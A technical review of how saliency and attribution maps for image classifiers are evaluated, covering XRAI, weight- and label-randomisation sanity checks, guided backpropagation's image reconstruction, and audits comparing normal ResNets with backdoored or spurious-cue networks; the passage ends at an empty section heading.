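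1. Segment the photograph six times, from fine to coarse. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels, so that they include the edges of objects.
2. Compute an IG map with black and white baselines.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each remaining segment, average the attributions of its pixels that are not yet in the mask.
4. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

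XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask. Because it averages attribution over each segment's pixels, a segment of 100 pixels with a total attribution of 5 ranks above one of 1,000 pixels with a total of 10. The published results use a variant of step 3 that averages over the new segment and the existing mask together.

Kapishnikov and colleagues used artificial two-pixel images to argue for using regions. Both pixels were essential to the score, but IG sometimes gave one of them zero attribution. Because the two attributions always had the right sum, the researchers concluded that regions are more reliable than single pixels. But completeness guarantees the sum in this example only because the region is the whole image. In a photograph divided into regions, a different path can still shift credit from one region to another.

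XRAI was tested by sharpening the highest-ranked parts of a blurred photograph and measuring how quickly the class probability recovered. On an Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720, Grad-CAM 0.703 and IG with the same two baselines 0.601. On a ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 0.760, slightly ahead of XRAI at 0.749, and IG scored 0.575.

Part of the lead over IG may come from the test. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured progress by the picture's compressed file size instead of the number of sharpened pixels, because they thought counting pixels was unfair to connected regions. But scattered sharp pixels compress badly, so file size probably favours connected regions.

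### What grouping hides and what it adds

Averaging signed gradients over a group measures how the score changes when the whole group becomes slightly brighter. A network that responds to contrast may not react to this change. If the score is x₁ − x₂ and both pixels belong to one superpixel, their gradients of 1 and −1 average to zero, so the superpixel looks irrelevant even though the network uses both pixels. Stripes and fur could cause this cancellation, though the deletion scores above suggest that it is limited when the groups are small.

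Grouping pixels into superpixels also adds edges to the map, because its values can change only at the borders between segments, which usually follow edges in the photograph. A crisp outline around a dog therefore comes from the segmentation program, and would appear even if the network responded only to the middle of the dog.

Finally, grouping can make two maps of the same photograph look more alike than they are. Structural similarity compares the average level and the pattern in small windows. If a window lies inside one segment, both maps are constant there, so their patterns count as identical. Suppose the segment has a value of 0.4 in one map and 0.6 in the other. Apart from small constants in the formula, the similarity is

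2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92.

The score is high although one value is 50% larger than the other. The larger the segments, the more windows this affects.

Gong and colleagues found that their maps were also more stable than those of XRAI and LIME, and attribute this to their fixed division of the image. But a fixed division also puts the borders in the same places in every map, which can itself make the maps more similar. One could measure this effect by filling the same segments with random numbers twice and computing the similarity of the two results. Only similarity above that level would be evidence that the networks agree.

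### Comparing maps at the same level of detail

Coarse maps can have an advantage in localisation tests as well. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of a map lies on the object. When several pixels share the highest value, a widely used software package counts a hit if any of them is on the object. This helps LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that also hides superpixels, because they give every pixel in a superpixel the same value. In *Playing the Network Backward*, about 1,000 pixels typically shared the highest value in these maps.

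The researchers therefore scored the maps in two other ways. In one, they drew one pixel at random from those with the highest value. In the other, they averaged every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The table shows the share of hits for a ResNet-50 on 565 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object masks.

| Method | Any highest pixel | One highest pixel | After averaging over blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
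| KernelSHAP | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.919 |
| IG | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.743 |
| Gradient map | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.630 |

When one pixel was drawn, KernelSHAP's lead over SmoothGrad shrank from 0.176 to 0.036, and LIME fell behind SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP and LIME are superpixel methods that do not use gradients, but superpixel gradients and XRAI also produce large areas with equal values, so the usual rule would favour them too.

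Averaging over blocks put SmoothGrad slightly ahead of KernelSHAP. The block-averaged scores are higher partly because a whole block shares the highest value, which makes a hit easier. This applies to every method, so they remain comparable. The gradient map gained much less than SmoothGrad, which suggests that averaging over noise and averaging over pixels remove partly different errors.

Comparing maps with different levels of detail can also put coarse maps at a disadvantage. In the comparison by Ye and Farnia, Grad-CAM had much higher structural similarity than IG, but its top-500 overlap of 0.110 was below the 0.163 of IG with noise averaging. Each cell in Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, so the top 500 pixels would fill less than half a cell. Their exact position depends heavily on how the software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. Averaging both methods'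 maps over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels before comparing them would show whether Grad-CAM is more repeatable or only coarser.

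## Tests that randomise the network or its labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its attribution map for a photograph should differ from a trained network's. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The first replaces the trained network's weights with random ones.

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Give the top layer, which produces the class scores, random weights and compute the map again.
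3. Move down one layer at a time, keeping everything above random, until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt", and trains a new network on them. The labels no longer relate to the pictures, so the network can only memorise which label goes with each picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it classified more than 95% of the training images correctly, although it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

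The tests used Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Inception v3's weights were randomised in 17 blocks. Four measures were used to compare the maps: rank correlation with the signs kept, rank correlation of absolute values, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map (HOG). All four averaged within 0.002 of zero between gradient maps and pure noise.

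| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered highlights |
| IG, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object's shape stays visible | Signs change, but the object's shape stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

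Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient map and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

Whether IG and gradient times input passed depended on the measure. In their maps, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Structural similarity, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM counts as passing, even though its structural similarity on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation.

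### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why random weights hardly affect guided backpropagation. In a layer with many random filters, a filter w is active on a small image patch y if w·y is positive. The active filters point in many directions, but their average points along y because their components at right angles to y cancel.

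The backward pass multiplies each active filter by the weight that links it to the class score and sums the results. In a random network, half of these weights are negative, so the ordinary gradient sums to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the terms with negative weights, and the rest sum to a multiple of the image patch.

For example, suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each occurring many times. Only the first two kinds are active. If their weights are +1 and −1 equally often, the gradient averages to (0, 0). If the negative weights are removed, the sum is proportional to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch. Repeating this for every patch reconstructs the photograph.

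Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, while the gradient map approaches Gaussian noise. Small filters help because a few hundred random ones are enough to cover the possible directions of a small patch. Guided backpropagation recovered the image less well from a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, than from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

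In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the filters no longer respond to every patch. Many first-layer filters detect edges, for instance, so patches without edges drop out. Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 removed much of the background from the map, but that training the dense layers above them, which turn the detected patterns into a decision between classes, made almost no difference.

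The map should therefore be nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. This second result is weaker evidence in favour of the gradient map, because that map can change just as much when the label stays the same.

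### How multiplication prints the image into the map

Guided backpropagation retains the image because it changes the backward pass, whereas IG and gradient times input retain it simply because they multiply by the input. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, point out that multiplying an image by two different random vectors gives two pictures that look very similar.

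An eight-pixel image shows this. Four pixels are black (0) and four are white (1), and A and B are the gradients of two unrelated networks.

| | Four black pixels | Four white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient A | 1, −1, 2, −2 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Gradient B | −1, −2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, −1, −2 |
| A times image | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| B times image | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −1, −2 |

The rank correlation between A and B is exactly zero, whether or not the signs are kept. After multiplication, the rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.89, because both maps are zero on the black pixels and nonzero on the white ones. With the signs kept, it is only 0.03. Inception v3 showed the same pattern.

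Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, which makes maps similar regardless of the network's weights. They also found that conclusions from sanity checks on images don't transfer directly to text.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of IG, replied to the original study that IG passes the weight test if the signs are kept. They are right about the numbers, and the blank pixels aren't errors, given a black baseline. But people usually look at heatmaps of absolute values, in which the two networks in the example are hard to tell apart. Someone comparing networks could look at the averaged gradients before the multiplication, or show positive and negative values in different colours.

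Gupta and Arora proposed a different remedy, which computes gradient times input for every class and keeps a pixel only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive or the lowest negative score of any class. If the scores are random and there are 1,000 classes, only about 2 pixels in 1,000 meet this condition, so the map goes almost blank. This happened when they randomised any layer of VGG-19. In the trained network, the predicted class has a much higher score than the others, and enough pixels remain for a recognisable map. The method therefore passes the test, but this doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the ones the network relies on.

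### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants were the methods that most resembled an edge detector. When they multiplied a photograph by its detected edges, the result looked very similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. They warned that a viewer who sees a bird's outline under the label "bird" may accept it as an explanation only because it matches what they expected.

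Adebayo and colleagues also showed how an untrained network can produce edges. Their example has one 3 by 3 filter, ReLU units and an output that adds up all the units. Each pixel feeds into nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the active ones. In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, which changes the sum, so the edge shows up in the gradient map even if the filter is random. They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

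A trained classifier may well depend on edges, so a saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output without being wrong. The resemblance is a problem because the same edges appear when the network's weights are random and its predictions are worthless.

### Whether the task decides the result

A map may also stay the same because the random and trained networks both respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network responds mostly to the digit, and a trained one should as well, so similar maps are not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

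They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one.

- In the first, half of the digits had lost their lower half, and the network had to recognise which ones.
- In the second, some digits came with an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, two small ImageNet pictures stood side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the label, and the network reached about 77% accuracy.

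In the published examples, guided backpropagation now produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. Both guided backpropagation and the gradient map highlighted the object that determined the label, in the digits with added shapes and in the picture pairs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient map.

These examples disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They fit the explanation by Nie and colleagues, because training on such a task can teach the convolutional layers to filter out the irrelevant object. But the original concern still applies to ordinary photographs and ordinary classifiers, where the maps looked the same and guided backpropagation also failed to distinguish between classes.

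*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) draws a narrower conclusion. A failed weight-randomisation test shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's architecture alone is enough to produce a convincing map, not that the method is generally insensitive to weights.

### Lower layers, skip connections and noise

A different criticism concerns the order in which the test randomises the layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do poorly when the weights become random. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches and tested three networks, these two methods predicted the drop in class probability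 substantially better than the gradient map, gradient times input and IG.

Their first explanation is that a network with random top layers still has its trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel blank before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16 with five seeds. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible, while the surface of a lake stayed blank.

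They also proved, for a single unit rather than a whole network, that strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and every large one is at least ten times as big as any small one. If the total contribution of the large ones is positive, the chance that the small ones outweigh it is at most about 3%.

When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, because skip connections carried much of the signal past that layer. A faithful map should then hardly change. The test rewards larger changes, so a method would have to add noise to score better.

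This argument explains why maps may change slowly during the test, but not why Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation's maps unchanged at the final step, when no trained layers are left. The method's success in the blurring test doesn't show that it is reliable either. Blurring removes edges, which most classifiers need, so a method that mainly finds edges could do well, as the edge detector did in one of Tomsett and colleagues' removal tests.

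Their second criticism is harder to answer. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, and Binder and colleagues proved that maps with zero covariance get close to the lowest possible score. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so a method that returns random numbers would easily pass a test that looks for low similarity. Other similarity measures share this weakness.

A map that is only partly noise can show the same effect. Suppose a method takes the output of an edge detector, with variance 1, and adds independent noise of variance 4 for each network. The correlation between the maps of any two networks is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The method would appear very sensitive to the weights, although the meaningful part of its map doesn't depend on them. Gradient maps are noisy, so this may explain some of their lead over guided backpropagation.

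Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. They suggest that starting the randomisation at the bottom layers might work better, because that destroys the strong activations first.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. With averaging, gradient-based maps changed much less when the network was randomised, while guided backpropagation scored about the same as it had without averaging. Removing noise in this way shrank the largest gap in structural similarity between any two methods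 by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values spread evenly over the bins. The score is

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network.

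The score is the relative rise in the map's entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. Entropy should rise because a randomised network should produce a less orderly map. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the gradient map and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original ranking, and no method did best on all datasets and networks. Purely random attributions scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes scored even lower than the random attributions.

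However, a histogram contains no information about position. If a four-pixel map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the highlight moves across the image, but the entropy stays the same and the score is zero. The entropy version therefore can't replace a comparison of maps for finding out which regions the network uses.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each test behaves when they make small or large changes to the images or the network. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods. One of the two revisions scored higher in every combination, though often by less than the margin of error. All the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed at least slightly when the weights became random, so they count all of them as passing a yes-or-no test. This is a much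 weaker standard than the one Adebayo and colleagues had in mind, because a change that readers can't see in the heatmap is of little use to them.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely run the weight test on new methods, including methods for vision transformers, but they run it in different ways. In the simplest form, they judge the maps by eye. For example, *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the blocks of a small transformer, DeiT, from the top down and concludes that its method's maps degrade. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also measures how similar the maps from another transformer remain, and finds more similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method based on random masks and finds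 that the map loses its structure after the first randomised layer, whether the test starts at the top or the bottom.

Whether a map passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) describes a transformer for medical images that produces its own map of important patches. Randomising all the model's weights left a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the old and new maps, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

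Both results can be true because the map has no negative values. If two unrelated maps have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). This is 0.963 when s is about a fifth of m, so any two fairly even maps would reach it. IG scored lower in the same test, at 0.628, but the difference mostly reflects how even each map is.

In May, *Playing the Network Backward* left out structural similarity because of the findings of Binder and colleagues. It compared maps at every stage of the randomisation and tabulated their similarity for the last stage, when all convolutional and linear layers were random, which avoids the problem of trained lower layers. But it measured similarity with HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, which noise also lowers and multiplying the maps by the image can raise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still randomises only the last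 three layers of VGG-16, so the objection about lower layers applies in full, though the paper presents the test as a supplement to others.

Another study from May, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomises ten layers chosen at random. It also shuffles the image's pixels and checks that the map changes. An edge detector would pass this second test, because shuffling destroys the edges, so the test can't show whether a map depends on the network. The study used 32 images and one random seed.

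The clearest result is from *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), which explains a transformer's decision by adding up contributions from parts of a bird or an aircraft. When the researchers replaced the learned class descriptions with random ones, accuracy on birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation of the contributions fell from 1 to 0. The method computes the contributions from those class descriptions, so a large change was almost guaranteed. The result confirms that the method works as designed, but it does little to show whether the parts are the right ones.

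### What failing and passing imply

If a map is the same for a trained and a random network but their predictions differ, the map doesn't reflect something that the predictions depend on. The test shows this only for the image, networks and display that were compared. The map may still mark the right pixels, since both networks may respond to the only object in the picture, and the method may still detect other differences between networks.

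Passing these tests implies much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for the purpose at hand. A map of random numbers passes the weight-randomisation test. So does the gradient map, even though on BlockMNIST it highlights a block that the network doesn't use.

Retraining a network changes its maps even when the labels stay the same, so low similarity after shuffling the labels isn't necessarily due to the shuffling. A fairer test would train several networks on correct labels and several on shuffled ones, then check whether maps differ more between the two groups than among the networks trained on correct labels.

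The more basic limitation is that these tests use random networks, which users can already recognise by their low accuracy. Users need maps to tell apart trained networks that are about equally accurate but rely on different things, such as an animal in one case and the grass around it in the other. A map that changes completely when the weights are randomised may still look the same for both trained networks.

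## Tests that compare normal models with deliberately altered ones

A network with a planted fault is a more realistic test than one with random weights. It can be as accurate as a normal network on ordinary photographs but give wrong answers whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know what the maps should show.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 12 reference networks with 24 altered ones. All 36 were ResNet-50s. The reference networks learned ImageNet with the same settings and differed only in the random seed. The altered networks belong to seven families:

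- Three learned from images with random noise added.
- Six went through adversarial training, with attacks of different strengths.
- One learned from stylised images, which make a network rely more on shape than on texture.
- Six contain a backdoor, so that a pattern called the trigger makes them predict a fixed class, whatever else the image shows.
- Four could use a spurious cue, because 10%, 30%, 50% or all of their training images had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner.
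- Three saw no training images of one class, such as backpacks or Welsh springer spaniels.
- One learned from a version of ImageNet with blurred faces.

Most networks in the first three families are clearly less accurate than normal on ordinary images, so a user could notice them without any map. Most of the other alterations hardly affect accuracy on those images. For example, the backdoored networks lost at most one percentage point.

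### The anomaly score

Because retraining alone changes a map, Denain and Steinhardt measured each difference relative to the variation among the reference networks. For one image, let z be the altered network's map and z₁ to z₁₂ the reference maps. Then

anomaly score = average of d(z, zᵢ) over the 12 reference maps / average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over their 66 pairs.

The distance d measures how differently another trained network, AlexNet, responds to two maps, and it matches people's judgements of similarity fairly well. Suppose there are only three reference maps, with distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 between them, and the altered network's map is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 away from them. The average distance is 0.3 among the reference maps and 0.6 from the altered network's map to them, so the score is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Another normal network would score about 1.

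A method detects an altered network if its average score over 50 ImageNet images is higher than that of each of the 12 reference networks. If a thirteenth normal network is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, this rule would wrongly flag it 1 time in 13, or about 8% of the time. The published formula, taken literally, also counts the zero distance between a reference network and itself, which would lower the reference scores by a twelfth and produce more false alarms.

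Retraining variation can hide a small change almost completely. Suppose every map is a common map plus a random deviation of typical length s, and the alteration adds a fixed shift of length δ. With ordinary straight-line distance, the score is about

√(1 + δ²/(2s²)).

A shift as large as the retraining variation (δ = s) gives a score of 1.22, but a shift one fifth as large gives only 1.01.

### Strong and subtle changes

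The table shows how many altered networks each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, detected the same number as Grad-CAM in every family. Caricatures are synthetic pictures that show what a layer responds to in an image; they are not attribution maps.

| Alteration | Networks | IG | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
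|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Stylised images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method detected the networks trained with noise or on stylised images. Three methods missed one adversarially trained network, which was trained with by far the weakest attack. Some adversarially trained networks also used a different batch size from the reference networks, which may partly account for differences in their maps. The backdoor, spurious-cue, missing-class and blurred-face networks had the same training settings as the reference networks.

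IG detected one of the six backdoored networks, or 17%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 13, one would expect an average of about 0.5 false alarms among six normal networks, so this one detection is little evidence that IG responded to a backdoor.

Some of these counts depend on the distance measure. When Denain and Steinhardt replaced AlexNet in the measure with each of two other networks, guided backpropagation detected one or five of the backdoored networks, depending on the replacement, instead of four, and it detected one of the three missing-class networks. IG detected all four spurious-cue networks with each of the three measures.

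That success is surprising, because the 50 test images had no printed numbers. Leakage could explain it. A network that has learned to use a number in the corner may respond to whatever appears there, so IG can highlight the corner of an ordinary photograph. Such a map would be misleading to someone trying to explain one prediction but useful to an auditor. Backdoors may affect the maps less because a trigger is evidence for only one class, while the printed numbers are relevant to all 1,000. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

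### Picking out the images that show the fault

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether a high anomaly score identifies the images on which an altered network behaves unusually. For each network, they computed the scores of 40 normal images and 40 abnormal ones, such as images with the trigger. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and with so few images, anything between 40% and 60% can't be told apart from guessing.

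| Abnormal images | IG | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor trigger | 94–99% | 100% | 95–99% | 96–100% |
| With a printed class number | 42–85% | 69–80% | 53–55% | 51–70% |
| From the missing class | 46–61% | 43–69% | 58–81% | 40–74% |
| Harmonicas with faces | 85% | 87% | 76% | 79% |

IG thus identified triggered images almost perfectly, although it had missed five of the six backdoored networks. These results are compatible because the detection test used ordinary photographs, on which a backdoored network behaves almost normally, so a faithful map should look almost normal too. The backdoors must still have some effect on how the networks process these photographs, since caricatures detected all six networks.

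A simple calculation shows how much the choice of images matters. If a share p of the test images reveals the fault, with an average score of a, and the rest score 1, the overall average is

1 + p(a − 1).

If the highest reference score is 1.05 and affected images score 1.5, the test succeeds only when more than 10% of the images are affected. A missing class affects only about 0.1% of images, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the chance that 50 random images include any from that class is about 5%. The test's failure to detect missing classes is therefore hardly due to the maps.

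The near-chance results on images from the missing class are more informative, but they don't prove that the maps are wrong either. A network that has never learned "Welsh springer spaniel" probably relies on the same dog in the image as the reference networks do, but classifies it as another breed. A map wouldn't show that difference, because it only marks where the evidence is.

The high scores on backdoors may also reflect differences in the predicted class, because each map explains the class that its own network predicts. When the trigger is present, the backdoored network predicts its target class, while the reference networks usually predict the correct one. Comparing these predictions would have revealed the images with triggers without any map.

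IG did worst, at 42%, for the network trained only on images with a printed number. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. One possible reason for the low score is that this training makes the network behave abnormally on ordinary photographs too, which leaves little difference between the two groups of images.

Denain and Steinhardt consider both tests easy because their reference networks differ only in the random seed, half of the backdoors involved 30% to 50% of the training images, and the second test supplies the abnormal images, which a real auditor would have to find. They conclude that failing is strong evidence against a method, while passing is only weak evidence for it. However, the detection test was nearly impossible to pass for missing classes with so few random images.

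### Locating a known trigger

A map can differ from the reference maps without marking the trigger. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested whether maps mark the trigger. They planted backdoors in 36 networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) and computed maps of triggered images with seven methods. An edge detector outlined the highlighted areas, and a program drew one box around all of them.

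They scored each box by its overlap with the trigger, meaning the shared area divided by the combined area. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and checked whether the network again predicted the correct class. The recovery rate is the share of images for which it did.

The two scores can differ sharply. For a small trigger in the corner of the image, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had an overlap of 0.16 but a recovery rate of 100%, because its box was much too large and covered the whole trigger. Noise in a map can also greatly lower the overlap score. If a map marks a 20-by-20-pixel trigger perfectly but has one stray speck 40 pixels further up and to the left, the box grows to about 60 by 60 pixels and the overlap falls to 400/3600 = 0.11.

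No method was best in every test. As a corner trigger grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide, the recovery rate for gradient maps fell from 73% to 24% on VGG-16 but rose from 56% to 97% on ResNet-50. The VGG-16 rate fell because the maps highlighted only the trigger's edges. LIME had the highest recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers. But even a box that covered nearly all of the trigger sometimes left enough of it outside to cause the wrong prediction.

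Lin and colleagues concluded that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the whole trigger. Highlighting the whole trigger is a stricter requirement than the one in Denain and Steinhardt's image test, where guided backpropagation scored 100% for every backdoor.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses triggers for a similar benchmark because this design requires training only one network, allows automated scoring, and resembles real debugging. According to Denain and Steinhardt, most attribution methods in this benchmark found the approximate location of the trigger but didn't beat a simple baseline. The benchmark covers only cases where the engineer already has images that cause the failure.

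### Faults that maps show and faults that they miss

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately introduced several kinds of fault into small classifiers. In one experiment, every bird in the training images appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use them.

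The maps did highlight the background. The gradient map had a structural similarity of 0.62, and IG 0.70, to an ideal map with all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Random maps scored almost zero. A normal network's maps would have been a better comparison than random ones, because they may also contain a lot of background noise.

Mislabelled training images were harder to find using the maps. The researchers swapped 10% of the labels and compared two networks' maps of the same image, where one network had trained on the image's wrong label and the other on the right one. The maps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. As with the missing dog breed, both networks may have used the same pixels to reach different answers.

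In another experiment, networks trained for other tasks received pictures of clothing. The gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained to classify clothing, but the rank correlation was 0.001. People who looked at the two sets of maps might think they agreed, although their pixel rankings were unrelated.

The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for sale on a five-point scale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients (IG), the median was 3 for both networks. Participants firmly rejected networks with mislabelled training data, but mainly because the predictions were wrong.

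### Cues the auditor does not know about

In the bird and dog experiment, the researcher knows where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the person checking the model doesn't know the cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to associate one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

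The researchers checked that each altered network used its cue by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The altered network's prediction had to switch to the class linked to the cue in more than 85% of cases, while a normal network's had to switch in fewer than 10%.

The table shows the structural similarity of maps in the hand X-ray experiment, where the cue was the tag. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

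| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered network and ideal map, with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Altered and normal network, with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Altered and normal network, without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also to some extent when it didn't. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the altered network's was (0.71). Someone who saw a highlighted tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network depended on it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even when the researchers knew about it.

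The last row represents an auditor who has no images with the tag. Its similarity of 0.37 is low by the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, so the altered network's maps did look different, although they concluded from this row that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The similarity between two normal networks is missing. If that is also about 0.37, the difference is only variation from retraining, which the denominator of the anomaly score would account for.

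In a second user study, with 200 participants, half of the groups received a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the altered network a median recommendation of 3 out of 5, with or without the warning, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. Participants rejected the network, with a median of 2, only when they received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user specifies.

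### Information that people cannot see

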